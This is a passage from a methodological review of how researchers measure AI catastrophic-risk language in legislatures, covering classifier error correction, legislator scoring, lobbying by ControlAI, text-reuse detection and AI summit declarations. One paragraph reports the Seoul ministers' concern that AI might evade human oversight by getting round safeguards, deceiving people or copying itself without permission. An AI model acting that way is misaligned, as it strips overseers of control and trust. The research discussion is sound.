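Chueri and Törnberg checked Gemini's classifications against 538 speeches that their lead coder had classified by hand. The model's labels matched the coder's on 97.8 percent of the speeches, with a kappa of 0.947, a precision of 96.9 percent and a recall of 95.7 percent. These figures imply that both sets of labels marked 156 speeches as about AI and work and 370 as not, while the model wrongly included 5 and missed 7.

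A different coder read 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, with many borderline cases and rare categories. Agreement with the model fell to 85.8 percent and kappa to 0.679. These figures understate the model's accuracy on ordinary speeches, but they may be a better guide to how a model would handle catastrophic risk, where many passages are borderline. Both checks compare the model with one person at a time, so they don't show how often two people would agree.

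The scores for individual frames need more caution. Chueri and Törnberg report *micro-F1*, which pools all the categories and then combines precision and recall into one number. It was 0.893 for threat and opportunity and 0.878 for the responses. Common categories dominate a pooled score. Compensation for workers, their rarest response, made up 2.3 percent of response codes, so a model that missed every instance of it and got everything else right would still score about 0.99. If catastrophic risk were equally rare in a larger scheme, only its own precision and recall would show whether the model could recognise it.

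Catastrophic risk was not a category in this scheme. "Threat" meant a threat to jobs, pay or conditions at work, so a speech about human extinction that didn't mention employment would have been among the 14,094 that Gemini set aside. Those speeches would be a good place to start counting catastrophic-risk language, because they have already been found and Chueri and Törnberg plan to release the data behind their analyses.

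### Whether ChatGPT changed what members said

The studies show fairly consistently that attention rose. Suter and colleagues compared the years before and after ChatGPT and found a surge in every legislature they examined. Chueri and Törnberg can't make that comparison, because the speeches they analyzed begin in 2023, but they found that growth continued. Speeches matching their keyword search rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. Unlike the AI Index's count of mentions, this rate adjusts for how much members spoke, but it includes some speeches about automation in general.

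Researchers disagree about what members said once they were paying attention. Suter and colleagues found that ethics and regulation drove the surge, which suggests a change of emphasis, but Goldmann and Plümer found that the narratives hardly changed.

Some of this conflict may come from the difference between growth in the number of speeches on a topic and the topic's share of all speeches. Suppose a parliament held 100 speeches on AI before ChatGPT, 60 of them about regulation, and 500 afterwards, 300 of them about regulation. Regulation would account for 240 of the 400 additional speeches, but its share would be 60 percent in both periods. Suter and colleagues could then report a surge led by regulation, Goldmann and Plümer could report stability, and both would be right.

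The studies also cover different periods, and one that starts in 2014 includes years when few politicians had a settled view of AI. By 2020 the European Parliament was already debating how to regulate AI, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so Parliament already had a way of talking about AI that it could apply to ChatGPT. National legislatures without a major AI bill under way may have been freer to change how they talked about AI, and three of the four legislatures that Suter and colleagues studied are national. The results for the European Parliament, the only body in both studies, are quite compatible, since "ethical governance" and "calls for coordinated regulation" could describe many of the same passages.

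The type of text probably matters more. Suter and colleagues used transcripts of speeches, in which a member can react to last week's news. Parliamentary reports and resolutions go through committees and negotiation between parties, which tend to remove anything new or extreme. *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, a related conference paper by Goldmann, draws on debates and publications but uses only 18 documents from the European Parliament for 2020 to 2024. If Goldmann's study with Plümer uses a similar collection, it may have only a handful of documents from after ChatGPT's release.

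German evidence also suggests that the choice of speakers affects the result. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, coded 6,421 statements from parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers. The governing parties stressed the issues in the national AI strategy, while the opposition stressed quite different ones. Most speakers of every kind treated AI as a matter of technology policy. The statements were coded by policy field, with categories for health and labour but no obvious category for human extinction.

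A difference in what the researchers coded could explain the rest. In the conference paper, Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives from European Parliament and German Bundestag documents. The most common type in both was the "story of control", in which the speaker admits a problem but presents it as manageable through policy. Ursula von der Leyen's 2023 speech, which followed the extinction statement with proposals for governing AI, would presumably count as a story of control, as would a speech about biased hiring software that ended with a call for regulation. Parliament could therefore shift from discussing one danger to the other without any change in the type of narrative coded.

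Goldmann and Plümer's finding concerns how the stories turn out, not what they are about, so it is not evidence against the spread of catastrophic-risk language in the European Parliament. Testing whether the language spread would require coding the Parliament's speeches and reports from the same years with one codebook that includes a category for catastrophe.

### Why a rare category is hard to measure

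Adding the category is easier than applying it accurately. If AI comes up in fewer than 2 percent of speeches, and only some of those warn of catastrophe, the warnings will be a tiny fraction of any parliament's speeches. They may be rare even among speeches about AI, and in that case a classifier that is accurate by ordinary standards can produce mostly false alarms.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier searches 10,000 speeches for warnings. Its *sensitivity*, or recall, is 80 percent, meaning it flags 80 percent of real warnings. Its *specificity* is 98 percent, meaning it leaves 98 percent of the other speeches unflagged. In total, it flags 300 speeches, or 3 percent of the collection.

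| Invented collection | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real warnings | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Other speeches | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only 2 percent of speeches without a warning, but there are so many of these speeches that about two thirds of all flags are false. The true share of speeches with a warning is about 1.3 percent, less than half the share the classifier flags.

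A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can work this out without reading all 10,000 speeches. The flagged share must equal the real warnings that the classifier catches plus the other speeches that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

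which here is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.78, about 1.3 percent. This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to correct for imperfect medical tests.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity in the example were 99 percent, the true share would be 2.5 percent. If it were 97 percent, the true share would be zero, because false alarms would account for every flag. Below 97 percent the formula gives a negative share, a sign that the error rates are wrong. To estimate a specificity of 98 percent with a standard error of half a percentage point, the researcher would need to read nearly 800 speeches that contain no warning.

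Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of the same problem in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

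Even a model as accurate as the one Chueri and Törnberg used could flag more false cases than real ones in a rare category. Their check implies a specificity of about 98.7 percent, which worked well because speeches about AI and work made up 30 percent of the sample. If a model had the same error rates on a category that made up 1 percent of 10,000 speeches, it would flag about 96 real cases and 132 false ones.

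False alarms can also create a false trend. Once deepfakes, job losses and chatbots for children become regular subjects of debate, a legislature will hear many more speeches that resemble warnings of catastrophe but are not. If this lowered the specificity in the invented example from 98 to 97 percent while the true share stayed the same, the flagged share would rise from 3 to about 4 percent, and the researcher would report that warnings had increased by a third. A classifier that misreads one party's way of speaking more often can create a false difference between parties in the same way. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates separately in each group when they may differ, which for speeches would mean hand-coding a separate sample for each party or year.

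### Correcting the codes with a random sample

Most studies need more than an overall share. To test whether senators who warn of catastrophe sponsor more AI bills, a researcher must use the codes in a statistical model, where coding errors can distort the result in ways that are hard to predict. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated an analysis of this kind with codes that were 90 percent accurate. Confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 40 percent of the time.

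Their remedy is *design-based supervised learning*. The machine codes every document and an expert codes a random sample. The researcher decides in advance how likely each document is to enter the sample. That probability can vary, but it must be known and above zero for every document. The method then replaces each code with a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (expert code − prediction) / sampling probability

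For documents outside the expert-coded sample, the prediction is left unchanged. It normally comes from a statistical model that combines the machine's code with other information about the document. Egami and colleagues fit this model on expert-coded documents from other parts of the collection, so a document's own expert code doesn't influence its prediction.

In the invented collection, the prediction is simply 1 for a flagged speech and 0 for any other. A simple random sample of 100 speeches would contain only one warning on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. So the researcher reads half of the 300 flagged speeches and one in twenty of the 9,700 others, 635 speeches in all.

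Suppose she reads 150 of the flagged speeches, confirms 51 and rejects 99. Each confirmed speech keeps its value of 1, as do the 150 flagged speeches she didn't read. Each rejected speech gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.5, or −1. The flagged speeches therefore add up to 150 + 51 − 99, or 102 warnings. She also finds one warning among the 485 unflagged speeches in her sample. It gets a value of 1 / 0.05, or 20, because it stands for twenty speeches like it. The total is 122, close to the true 128.

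No speech can count as −1 or 20 warnings, so these values can't be used to judge an individual speaker. They are correct on average, even if the machine's codes are badly biased, and the later analysis requires only that. Chance can still affect the estimate, which would have been 142 if the researcher had found two warnings among the unflagged speeches.

Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on 500 texts that a language model had sorted for misinformation with 77.6 percent accuracy. The uncorrected estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by about 9 percentage points, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true share. Using 100 expert codes to correct the estimate removed any noticeable bias, and the intervals then contained the true share 96 percent of the time. In a second test, GPT-3 identified which of 10,000 bills from the US Congress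 were about the economy. When half the bills were about the economy, the method's error was 14 percent smaller than that of an analysis of the expert codes alone. The advantage grew to 31 percent after GPT-3 received a few worked examples, because better machine codes make the corrected estimate more precise.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses. For coding frames or ideology, the figure exceeded 65 percent in some set-ups. A researcher could deliberately produce a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions.

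Newer models should do better, since Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of wrong conclusions fell as accuracy rose, but even very accurate models led to some. They also found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions, so a high kappa between two people does not guarantee that a model can replace them.

Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the expected rate in tests, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. This would matter for catastrophic-risk language, because it is rare and gives a study few cases in which to detect an effect. A study that corrected its codes and found no link between warnings and legislation might have had too few warnings to find one. The main remedy is to code more speeches by hand, especially flagged ones.

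The correction also assumes that the expert is right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends it to the more realistic case in which ordinary coders read the sample and an expert reviews only some of their decisions. The expert can concentrate on speeches where the coders disagree, as long as every speech in the sample has some known chance of review. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert's codes alone, provided the ordinary coders' work was informative.

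Researchers still have to choose what counts as a correct code. For subjective categories, Chew and Williams define the true code as the one the expert procedure would assign. Two research teams could therefore correct their codes perfectly and still report different amounts of catastrophic-risk language in the same hearings, if only one team's rules count Dunn's rebellious computer as such language.

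## Scores for individual legislators and the sources of their wording

Predicting votes from catastrophic-risk language requires a score for each legislator, because a few committed members can make most of a chamber's warnings. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 project, scored members of Congress for about $300. Scores like these can't show whether a member's words were their own. In the British House of Lords, for example, some speakers had help from a campaign group.

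### Scoring Congress

The project's author had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worry about existential risk, and how much they focus on competition with China. The author plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

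The China scale runs from 0 to 100 but defines only three points. Members score 100 if competition with China is their only reason for a position on AI and they treat the race as a serious concern, and 50 if it is one reason among several. Members who think China is irrelevant and members who don't mention it both score 0, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. For existential risk, the instructions reserve the top of the scale for politicians who think AI endangers humanity and "not just the US", so that fear of losing to China isn't scored as fear of extinction.

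The author judged that roughly 20 members take AGI seriously and saw no partisan split among them. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. Some are listed for very different reasons. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally", while the entry for Nancy Mace, a Republican, describes her only concern as losing the race to China.

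The scores for existential risk looked mostly like noise when plotted against ideology, but most of the highest scorers were Democrats. The verdicts in the list of 21 show a similar pattern. With Sanders excluded, eight of the ten Democrats but only two of the ten Republicans are described as concerned about AI safety with little or no reservation. If party made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2 percent of the time. Three other verdicts contain a "somewhat" or a "maybe", and counting those members as concerned raises the figure to about 6 percent, so the strength of the evidence depends on a few borderline judgements.

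The author also noticed a faint U shape in the plot, with moderates less concerned than members at either extreme, but warned that the sample was small. A commenter pointed out that most politicians are not moderates, so most of the concerned ones would be at the extremes even if concern had nothing to do with ideology. For example, if 5 percent of each group were concerned in a hypothetical Congress of 160 liberals, 60 moderates and 160 conservatives, 8 liberals, 3 moderates and 8 conservatives would appear near the top of the plot. Comparing the rates within each group would avoid this problem.

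The project handled the June 2025 House hearing better than a word count did. Its list describes Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda, who gave the two clear warnings there, as concerned about safety. But according to its entry for Tokuda, that assessment rests on very limited public statements. The quotation in the entry is her question from that hearing, so this one question may account for much of her score.

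### Noise and missing members

The author checked many of the quotations and found very few errors. The author also spot-checked some of the scores but reported no agreement statistic. To reduce noise, the program averaged the scores that GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probability. If the model had a 60 percent chance of answering 90 and a 40 percent chance of answering 30, the member would get 66. Averaging reduces the randomness of a single answer, but it can't correct consistent errors in scoring a certain kind of speaker. A 66 could also mean moderate concern or a statement that the model might score either high or low.

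Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them off the plots. This was the right choice for a study of what members believe. The share of the 535 voting seats held by members who take AGI seriously would be about 4 percent if only the 21 on the list did, and 32 percent if all 151 omitted members did too. The true share is probably much closer to 4 percent, but the data don't establish that.

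In a study of public language, a score of zero is correct for a member who was in fact silent. But a web search is likely to find more statements from senators, committee chairs and members who seek press coverage than from a new representative whose only remarks on AI are in a hearing transcript. Differences between members' scores could therefore be partly due to publicity.

Commenters suggested checking the results with separate instances of the model and using another model to collect posts from Twitter. A second search would also give a rough estimate of the first one's recall. If the second search found 30 members who had warned of catastrophe, and the first had found 24 of them, the first search's recall would be about 80 percent. This estimate would probably be too high, since both searches would miss the same obscure pages.

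The scores also predate the September 2026 warnings from AI companies' staff, as well as the November elections. Repeating the project would show how Congress has changed only if the method stayed the same. A newer model that searched more thoroughly would find more warnings and could make members look more alarmed even if they had said nothing new.

One commenter, who had recently started working in politics, raised the more basic problem that public statements are not the same as beliefs, and that neither reliably predicts votes. A politician can express concern about a danger and then oppose every bill that addresses it, citing the flaws that any bill has.

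### Asking officials directly

Surveys come closer to measuring beliefs. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. If both samples were random, the rise was about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Support grew from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

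A survey can also record uncertainty. About a quarter of the officials answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the probability of a war between great powers. A search of public statements would probably miss people with no settled view.

Hatz and colleagues found that the parties differed more over policy than over AI's likely effects. If this is also true in Congress, Democrats may dominate the top existential-risk scores partly because they are more willing to call for regulation in public, rather than because they are much more afraid. But these are old surveys of local officials, 57 percent of whom thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and the headline questions covered surveillance, jobs and war, not human extinction.

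### ControlAI and the House of Lords

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, has worked systematically to change what British legislators say. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes giving 140 introductory briefings to legislators and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. The group asks legislators to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

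The House of Lords held two short debates on advanced AI in January 2026. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, and thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech" (Hansard, as copied on Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Ritchie said she understood from the group's briefings that no technical solution was in sight. On 29 January, Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and both he and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

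Peers gave 22 speeches in the two debates, excluding the ministers' replies. Three of the four speeches that thanked or credited ControlAI used the word "extinction", compared with two of the other 18. Foster spoke in both debates, but she thanked the group and mentioned extinction only in the second, three weeks after the first.

These numbers are small and don't show that ControlAI changed anyone's mind. In thanking the group, Foster didn't say when her contact with it began, and a debate on banning superintelligence invites stronger language than one on keeping AI controllable. Peers who already fear extinction are also more likely to accept help from a group that campaigns about it. Fairfax told the House that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties and had spoken on it again two years earlier, before ControlAI's briefings began.

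### Measuring shared text

Thanks are rare, so researchers also look for borrowed wording. *Text-reuse detection* usually starts by breaking each text into overlapping sequences of words. A six-word sentence contains two five-word sequences, one starting at the first word and the other at the second. The researcher then calculates the *Jaccard similarity*:

similarity = sequences in both texts / distinct sequences in either text

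The result is 1 if the texts contain exactly the same sequences and 0 if they have none in common. Political scientists look for reused text to trace how interest groups' model bills spread through legislatures, according to *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025).

The ministers' replies in the two Lords debates share several phrases. Lord Leong answered for the government on 8 January and Baroness Lloyd on 29 January. Both said that "we cannot be sure how AI will develop and impact society", and both named horizons of five, 10 and 20 years, although Leong added "perhaps even less than that" after "five". He continued, "Navigating this future will require", and she continued, "We need to navigate this future based on". Both then called for "evidence-based foresight to inform action" and for "technical solutions and global co-ordination", which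 Lloyd joined with the word "with".

Ignoring punctuation and capitals, and counting hyphenated words as one, Leong's passage has 39 words and Lloyd's has 38.

| Length of sequence | In both passages | In either passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 30 | 42 | 0.71 |
| 3 words | 21 | 52 | 0.40 |
| 5 words | 13 | 56 | 0.23 |

Comparing single words gives a high score, but unrelated speeches on AI also share many words. Five-word sequences are much less likely to match by accident, but small edits prevent a match. Without Leong's five-word aside, which he may have improvised, the five-word similarity would be 0.36.

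Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for copied news articles using five-word sequences and a threshold of 0.6. In a test, the method found 92 percent of reprints that they had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit and first line and cutting the last 30 percent. The same threshold would miss the resemblance between the two ministers' passages, even though anyone reading them side by side would see it.

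Lowering the threshold produces more real matches but also more false ones. In a sample of 150 pairs that the method flagged, Metales and colleagues judged 27 to be false, all because of standard text such as login pages. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised precision from 82 to 97 percent. Lords debates also contain a lot of standard text, since nearly every speaker congratulates a colleague on securing the debate. Speakers also reuse their own material. Lord Clement-Jones described the same cyber-espionage campaign in almost the same sentence on both days, which gives no evidence about whether he had contact with anyone else.

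The researcher must also compare short passages, because two similar sentences hardly affect the score for two whole speeches. The transcripts must be accurate too. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) puts the wrong names on an exchange on 26 January and attributes Lloyd's opening answer to Hunt. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) correctly shows Hunt asking the question and Lloyd answering it. Anyone using the faulty transcript would wrongly attribute the government's wording to Hunt, who campaigns for a moratorium.

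### What shared wording can show

The ministers' passages almost certainly have a common source, most likely a government briefing. Similar phrases appear on other days. Leong told peers on 3 February that there was "considerable debate" around superintelligence, as Parallel Parliament records, and had used the same words about AGI and superintelligence on 8 January. Lloyd had already referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" about both in a written answer of 17 December, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, so the phrase didn't originate in the January debates. A study that counted each appearance as a separate sign of ministers' concern would count one government position several times.

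Some of Fairfax's wording appears to come from ControlAI. He introduced the 2023 extinction statement as a warning from "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs of AI companies", and ControlAI's campaign statement introduces it with the same three kinds of people in the same order. Mentioning the extinction statement would be poor evidence of contact on its own, because the statement is public.

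Legislators also take wording from groups other than ControlAI. On 8 January Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology about "financial, societal, reputational" and mental health risks. Clement-Jones listed the same risks in the same order without naming a source. ControlAI lists him as a supporter, but this passage seems to have come from the Institution. Peers also had a briefing from the House of Lords Library. A researcher who compared speeches only with ControlAI's publications would miss these sources and overstate ControlAI's role.

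Some contact leaves no text to compare. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) counts more than 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to late 2025. Members of a community that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Baroness Berger, who asked the question that Leong answered on 3 February, did not mention ControlAI that day. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by July she was leading a push through ControlAI for AI to be recognized as a security threat, but this doesn't establish that the group helped with her February question.

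Even proven contact with a campaign is weak evidence that a legislator believes its message. A peer may read out a briefing because it is well written and there is little time to prepare for the debate. Signing ControlAI's statement is a stronger signal, and lgonza reports that 125 legislators had done so by May 2026. About 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, but politicians who agree to meet are probably more open to the message than others.

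A better test would use the dates of ControlAI's briefings. If ControlAI released them, a researcher could check whether legislators' language changed more after their first briefing than the language of legislators who had not yet had one changed over the same period. This would help separate the effect of the briefings from that of the news, which reaches all legislators at once. The test would work best if ControlAI had chosen the order of the briefings at random, since legislators who are becoming worried may ask for earlier ones.

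Influence on a decision is harder to establish. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, claims that the group's work led to the two Lords debates. This is plausible, since both peers who secured the debates thanked ControlAI, though García Martínez also credits visible harms such as deepfakes and the speed of AI development for legislators' growing interest. The debates did not win the policy that ControlAI wanted. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported that Lloyd dismissed the call for a moratorium and argued that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and using AI. Neither Lloyd nor Leong used the word "extinction" in replying to the debates, although Fairfax and Foster had asked the government to acknowledge the risk. ControlAI has had more direct influence on the text of a bill, the Artificial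 Superintelligence Security Bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the group drew it up for a Labour MP to introduce.

### Speeches and motions drafted by AI

Officials can also get their words from a chatbot. In the January moratorium debate, Lord Stevenson declared that his speech was entirely his own work. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for AI-written passages in texts from the British and Swedish parliaments. They took 1,400 texts from each country, dated 2014 to 2020, and had a language model summarise them and models write new versions from the summaries. They then trained a classifier that adds up weights for individual words and pairs of words to tell the originals from the new versions.

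The share of British texts with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.35 percent in 2021 to 15.5 percent in the first four months of 2026. In Sweden it rose from 1.0 percent in the 2021–22 session to 9.4 percent in 2025–26. In the latest period, 2.1 percent of British texts and 6.5 percent of Swedish texts looked AI-written as a whole. None of the texts included a disclosure of AI use.

The paper calls all of these texts motions, but the British ones are written statements, recorded in Hansard, that ministers use to make announcements to Parliament. They are therefore better evidence about ministers and their departments than about ordinary MPs. The Swedish texts are real motions, in which members propose policies.

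ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the flags from that year are almost certainly errors. Edinburgh Napier University (2026), where some of the researchers work, reports 243 flagged texts out of about 4,200. If the classifier wrongly flagged human-written texts at the 2021 rate every year, about 95 of the 243 flags would be errors. The error rate may not be constant, since the classifier flagged 3.5 percent of texts in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last weeks of the year. But error rates close to these can't explain the rise to 15.5 percent.

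The US Congress shows a similar trend. In *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, Gillham (2026) classified 8.4 percent of longer floor remarks in 2025 as probably AI-written, and 12.2 percent in 2026 up to mid-August. Gillham's company sells AI detectors, so it has an interest in high numbers. Decker's estimate was higher, at 25 percent, but it came from a different detector and covered documents submitted to the Record.

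AI drafting could change how often a term appears even if officials' views stay the same. Suvanto and colleagues found that the AI-written texts tended to use "United Kingdom" where people more often wrote "UK". Nobody appears to have tested whether chatbots similarly tend to use "existential risk" in place of plainer warnings. Suppose officials give 100 warnings a year, and a word list catches 40 percent of those that people write and 80 percent of those that AI writes. If AI's share of the warnings rose from 2 to 15 percent, the list would catch 46 warnings instead of about 41. The researcher would report a 13 percent increase in alarm, although officials had given the same number of warnings.

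Chatbots can also hide the source of a speech. Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 news articles while keeping every fact, and their text-reuse detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals. If an official asked a chatbot to rephrase a campaign briefing, the resulting speech could therefore share no matching sequences with the briefing. On 8 January Lord Goldsmith warned against "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and on 29 January Foster warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes". A search for five-word sequences would miss this resemblance, which could come from a shared briefing, a chatbot, one peer's memory of the other's speech, or coincidence. Conversely, two officials with no contact might use the same phrase because they had asked the same chatbot for help.

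Written questions to ministers doubled in 2025, and House of Commons clerks blamed AI for the increase, according to The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026). If the number of questions about AI catastrophe had stayed the same, their share of all questions would have halved.

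## Comparing summit declarations, executive orders and statutes

Officials from dozens of governments negotiate a summit declaration line by line, and any government can refuse to sign. The wording therefore shows what the signatories could all accept, which may fall well short of what some of them believe. A peer giving a speech, by contrast, decides what to say, even if others help write it.

Unlike speeches, executive orders and statutes can have legal force. A US executive order directs federal agencies until a president revokes it. A statute can bind companies, and a single definition in it can determine which companies must report to the government. A word's location in these texts therefore matters much more than its frequency.

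The summit declarations are also few and short. The one from the first AI summit has about 1,100 words and the one from the fourth about 900, so rates per million words are of little use, and a person can read all the declarations in an afternoon.

### What four summits agreed to say

The UK Government published the official text of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul in May 2024, leaders signed one declaration and ministers signed a longer statement the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains both. The Paris statement of February 2025 is on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025), and the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published the New Delhi text of February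 2026 as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The counts below exclude titles.

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Frontier AI | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (once) | "issues of control" (twice) | "frontier" (8 times) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | No | No | "frontier" (twice) | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China |
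| Seoul ministers, 2024 | No, but "severe risks" (6 times) | "evade human oversight" (once) | "frontier" (13 times) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China |
| Paris, 2025 | No | No | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No | No | No | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

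"Catastrophic" appears once across the five texts, and "existential" and "extinction" do not appear at all. A word list built from the 2023 extinction statement would therefore produce no matches even in the declaration from Bletchley, the summit most closely associated with such fears.

Concern about catastrophic risk probably became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul, although a count of the word "catastrophic" would show it disappearing. The Seoul ministers wrote of "severe" risks and described two. An AI system might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. On oversight, the Bletchley declaration had referred only vaguely to "issues of control". The ministers also hoped to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe,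 and to consider proposals before the next summit, in France.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. It uses "risks" once, when discussing the integrity of information, and "safety" four times, three of them in a short passage that commends the earlier summits. The New Delhi declaration uses neither word, but it uses "voluntary" ten times. "Frontier" still appeared elsewhere at that summit, in a separate set of voluntary pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) covers these pledges.

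Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a shift in the summits' focus from "safety" in Britain and South Korea to "action" in Paris, and then to the spread of AI around the world. The wording fits that account, but the hosts also changed, and a host has a lot of influence over the agenda. Four summits are too few to tell how much of the change reflects governments' views in general and how much reflects the priorities of France and India.

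### Signatures and drafts

The United States and Britain refused to sign at Paris, where the text had hardly any risk language, and signed at New Delhi, where it had none. Their reasons for refusing differed. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration contained little on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The Oman Observer reports that the United States had warned that regulation could hold back innovation. It appears that Britain found the text too thin while the United States found its direction too restrictive, so a dataset that coded both refusals as opposition to AI safety would misclassify at least one.

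The word "governance" may explain more about the American signature than "risk" does. It appears five times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation in New Delhi, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. This explanation is a guess from two texts, and the previous administration had signed declarations at Bletchley and Seoul that mention governance.

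The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. The Canadian copy of the Paris statement lists 60, The Wire reported that 61 countries backed it, and HCAMag later counted 64. For New Delhi, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsements by 21 February and later ones from Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The embassy's list of 89 includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it must predate their endorsements. India had already delayed the declaration's release by a day to attract more signatures, according to the Oman Observer.

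Drafts can show which words negotiators disputed. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft of the Paris text dated 7 February, in which participants were working towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version they merely take note of discussions elsewhere. The New Delhi draft of 10 February, in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final text and already lacks the words "risk" and "safety", so last-minute bargaining at the summit can't explain their absence. However, that draft was itself a revision, and an earlier one might have contained them.

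Researchers should count terms in the official texts, because journalists paraphrase. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) described AI's ability to "dodge human control", though the ministers' statement does not contain the word "control". MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) summarised a draft as calling for AI that is "safe and trustworthy", but "safe" appears in neither the 10 February draft nor the final text.

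Australia's official copy of the Seoul leaders' declaration often prints "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. The two letters look the same in many typefaces, but a search for "AI" misses the misprints. A search for "AI safety" finds seven uses in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and one in the Australian copy.

### Finding the words that set two texts apart

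The comparisons so far used words that a researcher chose in advance. The *log-odds ratio* instead scores every word by how strongly it distinguishes one text from another. A word's odds in a text are its count divided by the count of all other words. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's odds in the two texts, so zero means the odds are equal.

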